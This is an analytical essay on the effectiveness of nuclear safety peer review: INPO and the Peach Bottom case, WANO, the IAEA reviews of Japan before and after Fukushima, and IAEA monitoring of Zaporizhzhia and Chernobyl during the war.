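The NRC and the industry's own association, INPO, both reviewed Davis-Besse. Like the IAEA, INPO has no legal authority over the companies it reviews, as GAO noted in 1991. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If advice without legal force makes reactors safer anywhere, the evidence should be easiest to find at the plants INPO reviews.

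### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

The commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards, and nuclear companies created INPO in 1979 to do so. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged ever since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025). INPO has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, many of them on loan from the companies. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

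Each plant hosts a visit about every two years, alternating between a full WANO peer review by 18 to 25 experts and a smaller INPO visit. INPO is responsible for both, because it also runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta. Reviewers watch refuelling outages and test how operating crews handle emergencies on a simulator. They compare what they see with standards that INPO and the industry write together and that often go beyond federal rules.

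INPO then gives the plant an overall score. It began making these assessments in 1983 and later put them on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as performance at which "the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced". INPO tells the company's chief executive the score privately in a meeting at the end of the visit.

The industry's chief executives meet several times a year, and attendance is mandatory when they discuss plant evaluations. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the heads of poorly performing stations must explain their problems and plans to the others. The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

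A bad score also raises a reactor's insurance costs, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), reads INPO's reports and takes the score into account, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. NEIL can also charge its members a retrospective premium of up to ten times their annual premium, as InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries* explains, so a large loss at one plant could be expensive for the other members.

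If a company still does not respond, INPO's head can approach the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance harder to obtain, but it had never done so by 2007. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any reportable violation of federal rules that the company has not reported itself.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented use of these powers was at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania owned by Philadelphia Electric. The main record is Austin (1988), in which the company's president sent the NRC a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's board.

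| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the company's top two executives |
| December 1985 | INPO returns early and rates the plant 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO returns early again and raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut after reports of operators asleep on shift |
| August 1987 | Pate tells a committee of the board that the recovery plan is unlikely to bring lasting change |
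| September 1987 | INPO rates the plant 5 again |
| 11 January 1988 | Pate writes to the board |
| 3 February 1988 | The company's president, John Austin, resigns |

INPO spotted the decline more than two years before the shutdown. *Peach Bottom Chronology*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that INPO's 1985 evaluation listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. But INPO's warnings did not fix the plant. Pate described the company's managers as defensive, and INPO raised the plant's rating only five months before the NRC stepped in. The decisive information came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They told managers about the operators' conduct, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC.

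INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. It formed a panel of industry experts at the chief executive's request to advise on the recovery. When the company refused to let INPO see its interviews with staff, Pate insisted, and INPO's reviewer found that the misconduct was worse than managers had admitted. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. In his letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed head office. INPO asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

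Austin resigned 23 days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The timing suggests that the letter mattered, although the NRC had also rejected the claim that the trouble was confined to the plant. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That was far more than any insurance premium was likely to put at stake. The second reactor did not restart until December 1989. Peach Bottom is therefore good evidence that INPO can diagnose a badly run company and help remove its leaders, but the NRC had to close the plant first.

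### Other successes and misses

INPO's head told a federal commission in 2010 that INPO, in its first 15 years, had persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had resolved specific safety problems. These would be stronger examples than Peach Bottom if the regulator had not already acted, but that is hard to check because World Nuclear News' account does not name the plants.

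INPO also credits itself with part of the long improvement in American capacity factors and scrams, though that improvement has several other possible causes. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. No American plant was outside INPO, so such a model depends on assumptions about what plants would have done without it.

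Narrower campaigns are easier to examine. Between 1999 and 2003, scrams caused by main generator faults rose across the industry from about two a year to about five. INPO began special visits in 2004 and reported in 2007 that the trend had stabilised and might be starting to improve. This is weak evidence that the visits helped. If the true average had stayed at two, chance alone would produce five or more scrams in about one year out of 19. INPO also steps in when figures look bad, and some of those figures would improve anyway.

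INPO clearly missed the corrosion of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. In 2007 it said that it had not given any station a 5, its lowest rating, for over a decade, a period that includes the years when the lid was corroding. After the corrosion was discovered, INPO wrote recommendations that every American plant carried out, and in 2003 it began special reviews of leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems.

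### WANO and the split with Russia

WANO took INPO's method abroad after Chernobyl. It has a head office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Tokyo and Moscow, which operators join mostly by geography, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso. Before Fukushima, American plants had a WANO review about every six years. Every member now has one every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on*. WANO also decided to review the head offices of all its members by 2018, and in 2012 it began assessing its own regional centres (WANO 2015).

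More recently, members have begun sending WANO data on every unit each quarter, which lets it act between visits. WANO sends back a report on where performance may be slipping, for example because a maintenance backlog is growing. It chose which indicators to track partly by using machine learning on more than 1,000 past reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. In the Atlanta region, operators outside the United States have also agreed to follow INPO's policy of sorting stations into three categories and giving the weakest closer attention.

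According to WANO's *Peer Review*, managers at the Ohi plant in Japan were so busy meeting new regulations after Fukushima that their control of safety during shutdowns got worse. Reviewers pointed this out in 2015, and the plant's leaders made changes. The case is plausible, and it shows how peer review can catch a side effect of binding rules. But WANO picked this success story, and its account includes no before-and-after measurements.

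Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strained the regional system. Ukraine's operator, Energoatom, had already arranged for the Paris centre to take over its reviews that year. On 31 March, WANO's board transferred the company and all its plants from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The closed Chernobyl plant also asked to leave the Moscow centre, and its managers complained in Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* that the centre had never condemned Russia's actions.

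The Moscow centre kept working, and in April 2026 it held a meeting on repair documents at Russia's Novovoronezh plant, with participants from India, China, Türkiye, Armenia and Belarus, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026). By contrast, the EUR Association, through which European utilities try to influence the design of new reactors, suspended the Russian operator Rosenergoatom because of the war.

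Keeping Russian operators in WANO preserves a way to pass on safety warnings, which matters because an accident in Russia could harm its neighbours. But it may also weaken criticism, because Belarus and Türkiye depend on Rosatom for their reactors and their experts may hesitate to criticise its plants. Teams drawn from more than one WANO centre could reduce this problem. The Paris and Moscow centres carried out WANO's first joint review in 2017, at Ukraine's Rovno plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

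### INPO, WANO and OSART compared

| | INPO | WANO | OSART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse? | No law requires membership, but every US operator belongs, and losing membership would threaten its insurance | No law requires membership, but every operator belongs | Any state, because teams come only on request |
| How often? | About every two years | Every four years, with a follow-up after two | No fixed interval; a follow-up after about 18 months |
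| Who sees the result? | The company, its insurer and sometimes the NRC; other chief executives discuss poor performers | The member, under strict confidentiality | The host and its regulator, and often the public |
| What follows a bad result? | Earlier visits, a recovery plan, questions from other chief executives, higher insurance costs, an approach to the board | Closer monitoring and offers of help | A follow-up visit, if the host invites one |
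| Does it cover design? | Mainly operation, with special reviews of ageing equipment | Uses design information but does not judge the design | No |

Industry reviews are far more frequent than OSART missions. Plants that had hosted OSART teams by 2018 averaged fewer than two missions each in about 35 years, so a manager who ignored one team might retire before the next arrived. An American plant visited by INPO or WANO every two years would have about 17 visits over the same period.

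OSART's advantage is that outsiders can often read its reports. None of the three is a substitute for a regulator that checks whether a plant's design can withstand a flood or an earthquake.

### Is a shared fate enough?

The usual explanation for INPO's influence is that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company has a reason to care how the others behave. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from this idea and describes the surprising success of what he calls "communitarian regulation". INPO itself says that recognition of this shared risk is why the industry keeps supporting it.

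Suppose a severe accident would cost the plant's owner $10 billion, each of the 21 other companies $1 billion, and the public another $50 billion that no company would pay. A repair that cut the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 million to the owner, $31 million to the industry as a whole, and $81 million to the industry and the public combined.

If the repair costs $20 million, the owner would rather not do it, but the other companies would gain from it, so peer pressure helps. But each of them would gain only $1 million, so each may leave the arguing to someone else unless an organisation like INPO does it for them. If the repair costs $60 million, even the industry as a whole has no financial reason to want it, and only a regulator acting for the public would insist on it.

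From the start, an accident at one company's plant could hurt all the others, yet some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides published in 2011 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. INPO gained more authority only after senior executives reviewed it. Philadelphia Electric faced the same shared risk and received INPO's ratings and private warnings, but it did not change enough until the NRC closed its plant. Ellis, INPO's former head, has called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

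Profit is another reason for companies to cooperate with INPO. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million. At that price, preventing 11 scrams a year, or about one for every nine American reactors, would save companies as much as INPO's whole budget. Companies may therefore accept its advice most readily when improving safety also increases output.

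Of the nine new reactor companies taking part in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors in April 2026, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, even though an accident at any of them would hurt the rest. Some of the others said they might join later, and many are still years from producing power. The NRC plans to reduce inspections at existing plants, partly because Nieh considers the industry's own safety culture so strong. If INPO's authority depends on the regulator behind it, fewer inspections could weaken the safety culture the NRC is relying on.

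### Whether INPO's conditions exist abroad

Operators in different countries do share a fate. The Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to phase out nuclear power. But the other conditions are mostly missing internationally. Operators do not share one insurer, and no regulator has power over all of them. Many operators are state-owned, so their chief executives may care more about a minister's opinion than about criticism from foreign colleagues. Rosatom also competes with other companies to sell reactors, which gives them all a reason to hide weaknesses from one another.

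A strict national regulator can partly make up for WANO's lack of enforcement power if it reads WANO's reports, or at least inspects the same problems, and requires plants to fix them. Weak regulators do not do this, and they are probably most common where plants most need outside criticism.

WANO's Atlanta centre allows a partial test. Two of its members, the Chinese companies State Power Investment Corporation and China Huaneng, have agreed to INPO's system of closer attention for weak plants. A researcher could compare their reactors with those of Chinese companies in other WANO centres, since the same national regulator oversees all of them. The comparison would have to account for differences in reactor design, age and management.

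### What secrecy costs

Like some parties to the Convention, INPO argues that people are more candid in private. Members can compare performance data from across the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), but the details of each plant's evaluation remain confidential. The Peach Bottom letter is public because the company gave a copy to the NRC, which released it under American freedom of information law.

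INPO's claims about its plant ratings are hard to check because it published no counts with them. In 2007 it said that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 had stayed about the same while its standards rose. In 2025 it said that the number in the lower categories had "substantially declined". If standards have risen, a 2 today may not equal a 2 in 1990. The NRC, by comparison, publishes the performance category of every reactor. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) lists the five that needed extra inspection after 2025.

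Researchers could use INPO's unreleased scores to find out whether low scores came before a plant's scrams and NRC violations or only after them, and whether plants with low scores improved faster than their earlier record would predict. INPO and WANO carried out 33 plant reviews in the United States in 2006. At that pace, INPO would have made more than 1,000 assessments since 1983. It could release the scores after ten years, when few of the managers involved would still be in their jobs, and keep the interviews private.

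## Examining the main failure: Japan before and after Fukushima

In October 2010, a WANO team returned to the head office of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to check what the company had done about an earlier review. Five months later, three reactors at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down. By then, Japan had also hosted an IAEA review of its regulator, taken part in the Convention's review meetings and helped write the IAEA safety standards.

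### What failed in March 2011

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. Its operating reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which TEPCO had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The water disabled most of the generators and electrical equipment, as well as the batteries at two of the three reactors that melted down. The plant's staff had no adequate plan for cooling several reactors without power.

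No review team could have predicted the 2011 tsunami. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* (2012), from the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, found that seismologists had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in the area. But a government research body had warned in 2002 that an earthquake causing a large tsunami could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Experts disagreed, and in 2006 the government's disaster council left that kind of earthquake out of its planning.

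Without settling this dispute, reviewers could have asked what would happen if a wave exceeded the design height. TEPCO had put the chance of that at about 1 in 10,000 per year and concluded that the risk was not high. If every such wave caused core damage, tsunamis alone would add a core damage risk of about 100 in a million per year, twice the total risk of the invented plant with the open fire door. TEPCO's conclusion therefore depended on how well the plant would cope with flooding, and reviewers could have asked TEPCO to demonstrate that.

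Other weaknesses were visible on paper. Japanese plans for severe accidents covered only faults that began inside the plant. The design guide required reactors to survive a total loss of alternating current power for only about 30 minutes. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power.

### Six days in June 2007

Japan asked the IAEA for a narrow review of this system. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes how ten outside experts from nine countries, led by the heads of the French and Finnish regulators, worked in Japan from 25 to 30 June 2007 and covered only the safety of nuclear power plants. They spent three days on presentations and discussions and a fourth on visits and interviews, then gave NISA a draft report at midday on the fifth day.

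A smaller team had come for four days in February to choose the topics. NISA's programme for that visit included earthquake design and accident management, but neither was among the twelve policy topics chosen for June. The eight IAEA documents that the team used as criteria dealt mainly with how regulators should work, and did not include the IAEA's existing standards on plant design and flood hazards. The final report does not discuss tsunamis or flooding.

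The team had the relevant facts about NISA's independence but judged it generously. It noted that the economy minister signed reactor licences, and that many NISA staff were career officials who rotated through the ministry's other departments. But it called NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency it was attached to, because the law required the minister to put safety first in any conflict. It suggested only that legislation could reflect this independence more clearly.

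The later inquiries disagreed about how serious the problem was. The Investigation Committee criticised NISA's lack of control over its personnel, but thought a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had in practice secured NISA's independence by checking its work. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament was much harsher. In 2012 it called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident found that Japanese regulation had fallen short of international practice in several areas, including reassessing hazards and managing severe accidents.

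The 2007 IAEA team had seen part of this. It recorded that Japan had no legal rules for accidents beyond the design basis (those worse than a plant is built to withstand) because officials considered preventive measures sufficient. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team responded with a suggestion, the weaker grade of finding, that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach.

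This wording made the suggestion easy to satisfy. Six of the team's 28 recommendations and suggestions called for NISA or its processes to "continue" something, so a follow-up team could have recorded progress as long as work was under way. The team's five high-priority matters included NISA's management system and its relations with industry, but not severe accidents.

The team's most relevant warning was that events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan. It recommended that NISA make sure operators learned from such events, and gave broken pipes and clogged filters as examples. It could have added the flooding of India's Madras plant after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The IAEA held a workshop about the flooding in India in 2005, but NISA's delegate could not attend because an earthquake had just affected the Onagawa plant in northern Japan.

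The first good practice in the report was Japan's habit of improving its laws after incidents. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to its accident report, shows that Japan did this regularly. A 1999 accident at a fuel factory in Tokaimura killed two workers and led to an emergency preparedness law and a larger Nuclear Safety Commission. In 2002 TEPCO's falsification of safety records led to legal requirements for quality assurance. These were improvements, but a country that reforms mainly after its own accidents may not prepare for a kind of accident it has never had.

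### The follow-up that Japan postponed

In August 2009 NISA invited a follow-up mission for February 2010, and in September it held a preparatory meeting. On 25 November it asked the IAEA to postpone the visit, and it had not issued a new invitation when the earthquake struck. *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021), a commentary first published in Japanese in 2011, states that Japan had not applied for a follow-up, but the dated letters that the Investigation Committee describes are better evidence.

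NISA had a reasonable excuse. The 2007 team had visited TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on 28 June, and less than three weeks later an earthquake hit it and started a fire. NISA then spent much of its time checking whether reactors could withstand earthquakes. The first round mainly covered shaking, and tsunamis were left for the final reports, which were still unfinished in March 2011.

But NISA officials also told the committee that they wanted to invite the team only once they were confident they could deal with the earlier findings to some extent. They expected to resolve most of the issues in two or three years. This is the selection effect described earlier, but at the follow-up stage. The host put off the check because it had made too little progress.

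By contrast, the director of Sweden's regulator, SKI, had asked his government to have international experts examine the agency's competence after a 1992 incident at the Barsebäck plant. A valve had opened by mistake, and loosened insulation had partly blocked the water supply to an emergency cooling pump. According to Morimoto and Sawada, no country's safety reviews had considered this possibility. The experts found SKI's work good but many of its procedures undocumented, and SKI built a new management system in response.

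Frequent changes of leadership made it harder for NISA to act on advice. The 2007 team suggested that NISA reconsider how often it rotated staff, particularly senior managers. The director general who had welcomed the team left the following month. His successor left in July 2009, a month before NISA invited the follow-up. Morimoto and Sawada list six heads of NISA in just over ten years, whereas SKI's directors served an average of seven years.

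Holding the follow-up in February 2010 would probably not have prevented the accident. NISA had started a joint study of severe accident rules in December 2009, so the team might well have graded the suggestion as making progress. Even a blunt warning would have left only 13 months to install new equipment.

### What officials already knew

Three months before the 2007 mission, a panel of Japanese officials and experts discussed a draft IAEA guide on managing severe accidents. The draft covered earthquakes, floods and damage to spent fuel pools. According to one of the panel's papers, Japan's own measures covered only internal events in an operating reactor. Japan did not mention this difference in the comments it sent the IAEA in 2007 and 2008. It then accepted the guide, which the agency published in 2009.

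In October 2008 the Nuclear Safety Commission met outside experts to discuss accident plans for a new reactor at Tomari, and its staff described what the draft IAEA guide would require. The experts concluded that plans should cover major earthquakes and that assessments should include floods. The commission received their opinions in January 2009 but did not pursue them because it was busy with the earthquake checks. NISA had scheduled its first public discussion of severe accident rules for 18 March 2011, a week after the tsunami.

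Japanese officials openly resisted another IAEA standard. Since 2002 the agency had required plans for a zone close to the plant from which people could leave as soon as the core was in danger, before any release if possible. It later recommended a radius of 5 kilometres for large reactors, with a second planning zone reaching up to 30 kilometres. Japan had one zone of 8 to 10 kilometres, based on the assumption that the containment would hold. In March 2011 the government had to evacuate everyone within 20 kilometres.

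The Nuclear Safety Commission considered adopting the inner zone in 2006. NISA objected that a large release was extremely unlikely and that the change would alarm local people. A member of the commission told the inquiry that NISA's director general, Kenkichi Hirose, had warned at a lunch that May, "Don't wake a sleeping child." The revised guide mentioned the zone only in an appendix.

Hirose also welcomed the IRRS team as director general a year later. The team did not use the IAEA's emergency standard as a reference, although missions to France, Germany and the United States did. The reviewers therefore did not examine a subject on which their host had recently rejected international advice. The inquiry did not explain in its report why the mission to Japan differed from the others.

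Several officials said they had found it hard to admit any risk in public. Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed NISA at the time of the accident, told the committee that even supporters of nuclear power would ask why problems remained after earlier assurances of safety. A new severe accident rule would have implied that existing plants were not safe enough. Advice from abroad could not remove that obstacle, and publishing the advice might have made officials more defensive.

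Although Japan was behind on international standards, its experts took a leading part in rewriting the IAEA's guide on flood hazards. The new text drew on a Japanese method for estimating tsunami heights, and the 2010 draft also proposed waterproofing as an extra layer of protection. A staff member at JNES, NISA's technical support organisation, said that the people responsible at both organisations had paid no attention to that passage.

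### Reviews of plants and of TEPCO

OSART teams had visited five Japanese plants: Takahama in 1988, Fukushima Daini in 1992, Hamaoka in 1995, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2004 and Mihama in 2009. No team had visited Fukushima Daiichi. A team there could have examined emergency planning, one of the programme's standard subjects, but would not have judged the design of the sea defences.

WANO's review of TEPCO's head office came closest to examining the people who made the decisions. In 2008 experts from six countries found that the company had no policy document defining safety culture and that employees differed in what they understood it to mean. TEPCO wrote seven principles, distributed a booklet about them and ran training sessions. In October 2010 the follow-up team gave safety culture the highest of three grades, meaning that the company had solved the problem or soon would. It gave the other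 four areas the middle grade, and the team's leader said that progress seemed slow.

This case is evidence against relying on follow-up grades. TEPCO had done what the reviewers asked. But on 3 March 2011, eight days before the earthquake, it asked a government ministry to soften the wording of a draft report on a huge ninth-century tsunami, arguing that the text implied such earthquakes had happened often. The request did not affect the accident, but it suggests that the training had not changed how the company responded to unwelcome evidence.

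Other parties to the Convention also had reason to ask Japan about natural hazards, since its national reports, according to the IAEA, mentioned the earthquakes that affected Onagawa in 2005 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007. The discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the other parties asked.

### Whether binding rules did better elsewhere

In the United States, a binding NRC rule required each plant from 1988 to cope with a loss of power for two, four, six or eight hours, depending on its design. Japan kept its 30-minute guideline after a review in 1993. During that review, officials asked the power companies to explain in writing why 30 minutes was enough, and the final report closely resembled TEPCO's answer. The Investigation Committee called this inappropriate conduct for a regulator.

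But copying the American rule would probably have changed little at Fukushima. It would have required Japanese plants to withstand a blackout for four hours, and studies showed that reactors of the type at Fukushima could already last about eight. The actual blackout lasted more than a week. The American rule covered blackouts caused by snow, hurricanes and tornadoes but not by earthquakes or floods, which was also the most important weakness in Japan's approach. Morimoto and Sawada also doubt that a stricter blackout rule would have prevented the accident, though they think it would have made the operators' response more reliable.

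A later American order, issued by the NRC after the attacks of September 2001, was more relevant. It required plants to prepare for explosions and fires that disabled large areas of a site, and to have ways to keep cooling the reactor and spent fuel. Nils Diaz, a former NRC chairman, said in 2011 that similar measures would have mitigated the accident in Japan. This is plausible, but he was judging with hindsight, and the tsunami could have destroyed equipment stored in its path.

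Secrecy kept this idea from spreading. NISA officials visited the NRC in 2006 and 2008 to learn about its work on aircraft crashes. One of them recalled that the NRC had offered a briefing on condition that nobody took notes or recorded it. The NRC later refused to give NISA the text of the order. NISA treated the subject as a terrorism issue and did not share what it learned with the people responsible for accident planning. But from March 2009 secrecy was only a partial excuse, because the NRC had by then published similar requirements in its ordinary safety regulations.

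Two comparative studies suggest that Japan could have done better even without a new kind of international authority. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), James Acton and Mark Hibbs argued that the plant could have withstood the tsunami if its owner and regulator had followed international best practice. They pointed to European countries that had strengthened their plants after a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999. National regulators had the power to order this work, but the lesson they applied was freely available to Japan.

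In *The Fukushima Disaster and Japan's Nuclear Plant Vulnerability in Comparative Perspective* (2013), Phillip Lipscy, Kenji Kushida and Trevor Incerti compared the height of 89 coastal plants around the world, the height of their sea walls, and the position and protection of their backup generators. Japanese plants were relatively unprotected by international standards, but protection varied widely both inside and outside Japan. Older plants and those owned by the largest companies tended to be the least protected.

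The differences among Japan's nuclear plants matter because all the plants had the same regulator. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and survived, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. No OSART team had visited Onagawa. A binding rule could have forced weaker companies to match that protection, but only if the regulator had set the required height correctly.

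### Why the reviews did not help

The record supports a different explanation for each of three weaknesses. Reviewers knew how NISA was organised but misjudged its independence as adequate. They saw the gap in severe accident planning but could not compel Japan to close it, and they did not press hard. No review team was assigned to examine tsunami protection, because sea defences fell outside the scope of IRRS, OSART and WANO reviews.

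Giving the reviewers more power would therefore not have been enough. Suppose a broader mission in 2007 had a 30 percent chance of asking about flooding, Japan had a 50 percent chance of accepting its advice, and TEPCO had a 40 percent chance of finishing the work by March 2011. The mission would then have had a 6 percent chance of protecting the plant (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4). Making the advice compulsory would have raised this to 12 percent, as would doubling the chance that the team asked about flooding. Doing both would have raised it to 24 percent. Even then, TEPCO might not have finished the work in time, which is a reason to hold such reviews early and repeat them.

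### How inspectors gained free access

The 2007 mission also recommended that inspectors have the authority to enter facilities, interview people and examine documents at any time. Japanese law then allowed them to carry out formal inspections, interview staff and request certain information only at set times. Outside those times, some inspections depended on what the team called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator.

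| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2007 | The IRRS team recommends access at any time |
| November 2009 | NISA postpones the follow-up mission |
| March 2011 | The Fukushima accident |
| September 2012 | The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaces NISA |
| January 2016 | A second full IRRS mission asks Japan to change its inspection law |
| April 2017 | Japan amends the law |
| January 2020 | An IRRS follow-up team visits |
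| April 2020 | The new inspection system takes effect |

The second mission was much larger than the first. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), it involved 19 senior regulators from 17 countries and covered almost everything the NRA regulated. The team praised Japan for creating an independent regulator with greater powers, and for quickly writing the lessons of the accident into its legal framework. Those lessons led to rules on natural hazards and severe accidents, and to a duty to upgrade existing plants. But the team called for legislation that would let the NRA make its inspections more effective.

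The new regulator and safety rules resulted mostly from the accident and the domestic reform that followed. Japan had made those changes before the 2016 IAEA team arrived. A separate IAEA team had visited soon after the accident and recommended mobile power and water supplies, but by then the need for them was obvious.

There is stronger evidence that the missions helped change inspections. The reforms after the accident were an ideal opportunity to rewrite Japan's inspection law, but it still needed changing almost five years later. Japan then amended it within 15 months of the second mission, which suggests that the mission at least brought the change forward. The NRA may have wanted the change anyway, since the IAEA noted that the NRA's self-assessment had already identified several of the problems the team raised.

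The first recommendation had produced no change in the law in the years before the accident, so the advice alone was not enough. By 2016 the advice was going to a regulator that was more independent and had a public reason to show that it had changed. Japan has kept inviting reviews since then, including another IRRS mission in 2026. But the clearest case of a mission influencing Japanese law concerns a weakness that did not cause the accident, since free access for inspectors would not have raised the sea wall at Fukushima Daiichi or moved its generators.

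## Judging the IAEA's presence at Zaporizhzhia and Chernobyl in wartime

Peer review is designed for a host that controls its plant and wants advice on running it. TEPCO, for example, could have moved the generators at Fukushima Daiichi out of reach of a flood. At Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, the danger comes from a war. Fighting keeps cutting the power lines, which no plant manager can prevent, and another state's army has held the plant since March 2022. The IAEA cannot order that army to leave, and its staff cannot defend the site.

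### From the invasion to December 2026

Russian troops occupied the closed Chernobyl plant on 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion, and left at the end of March. They captured Zaporizhzhia, which has six reactors, in early March and are still there. IAEA staff arrived at Zaporizhzhia that September, and rotating teams have been there continuously since.

The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, wrote two lists for judging conditions. The Seven Pillars, from March 2022, describe what any nuclear site needs to stay safe during a war. The Five Principles, presented to the UN Security Council in May 2023, apply only to Zaporizhzhia. Under them, nobody should attack the plant or attack from it, base heavy weapons or combat troops there, or put its outside power supply at risk. Both sides should protect its essential equipment, and nobody should undermine the other four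 principles. The UN General Assembly called on both sides to follow the two lists, but neither is legally binding.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) records what its team found at Zaporizhzhia between June and August 2025.

| Pillar | Situation at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|
| Physical integrity | No new damage to reactors or fuel stores; frequent explosions and drones nearby |
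| Safety and security systems | Generators passed their tests; maintenance less thorough than in peacetime |
| Operating staff | Numbers stable, but recruitment difficult and stress continuing |
| Outside power | One working line out of ten |
| Supply chain | Supplies came from Russia; the team could not enter the central warehouse |
| Radiation monitoring and emergency plans | Radiation normal; new emergency plan still awaiting Russian approval |
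| Communications | No official contact with Ukraine's regulator |

The agency judged six of the seven pillars wholly or partly compromised at Zaporizhzhia, and three at Chernobyl. In February 2025, a drone damaged Chernobyl's New Safe Confinement, the steel arch over the destroyed reactor. Radiation around the arch stayed normal, but the damage made a release more likely if the unstable structures inside collapse. That October, a strike on a substation cut power to the arch for three hours, according to the British diplomat Kitsell (2025) in *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine*.

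The Zaporizhzhia plant lost all outside power nine times in the first 40 months of the war, up to July 2025, and another 19 times in the next 17 months, about five times the earlier rate. The 28th loss, on 25 November 2026, left the plant on emergency diesel generators, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Outside power returned on the evening of 5 December, according to the plant's Russian managers, cited in AFP's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026). All six reactors are shut down and cold, but their fuel still needs cooling.

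### What the teams did and could not do

The clearest achievement is independent reporting, without which outsiders would have to choose between Russian and Ukrainian accounts. By August 2025, 176 IAEA staff had served on 217 missions to Ukraine's five nuclear sites. On 12 July 2025, the Zaporizhzhia team heard about 1,000 rounds of small-arms fire from inside the perimeter and near the training centre, and the next day it found casings around two reactors. Another team visited a substation to learn why the plant had lost power on 4 July. Debris from an intercepted drone had triggered the equipment's automatic protection.

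The IAEA has also arranged nine local ceasefires for repairs to power lines and, by January 2026, had organised 196 deliveries of equipment to Ukraine, according to its *Update 336*. Russia supplies Zaporizhzhia, so the deliveries probably helped other sites more.

The IAEA's influence on the state of the reactors is harder to establish. In 2025 the agency understood that none would restart while the war endangered the plant. But the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 had left the plant short of cooling water. Its managers said that running even one or two reactors would require a new pumping station, which they expected to build only after the war. The reactors would probably have stayed off even without the IAEA's advice.

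The IAEA's governing bodies repeatedly called on Russia to withdraw, but Russia did not. The agency also did not restore the Ukrainian regulator's control. In June 2025 Russia's own regulator was inspecting the Zaporizhzhia plant before deciding whether to license two of its reactors. The IAEA team could not enter the western part of any turbine hall, where it reported a military presence, so it could not confirm that the plant was free of heavy weapons.

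Even the team's movements depended on the armies. The agency called off a staff rotation in early 2025 because of fighting, although both sides had promised safe passage in writing, according to the IAEA's *Update 274* (2025). Expert visits did not reliably protect other sites either. In October 2025 Russia struck substations that IAEA teams regularly inspect, according to the Ukrainian foreign ministry's *Statement of the MFA on Russia's Strikes Against Substations* (2025).

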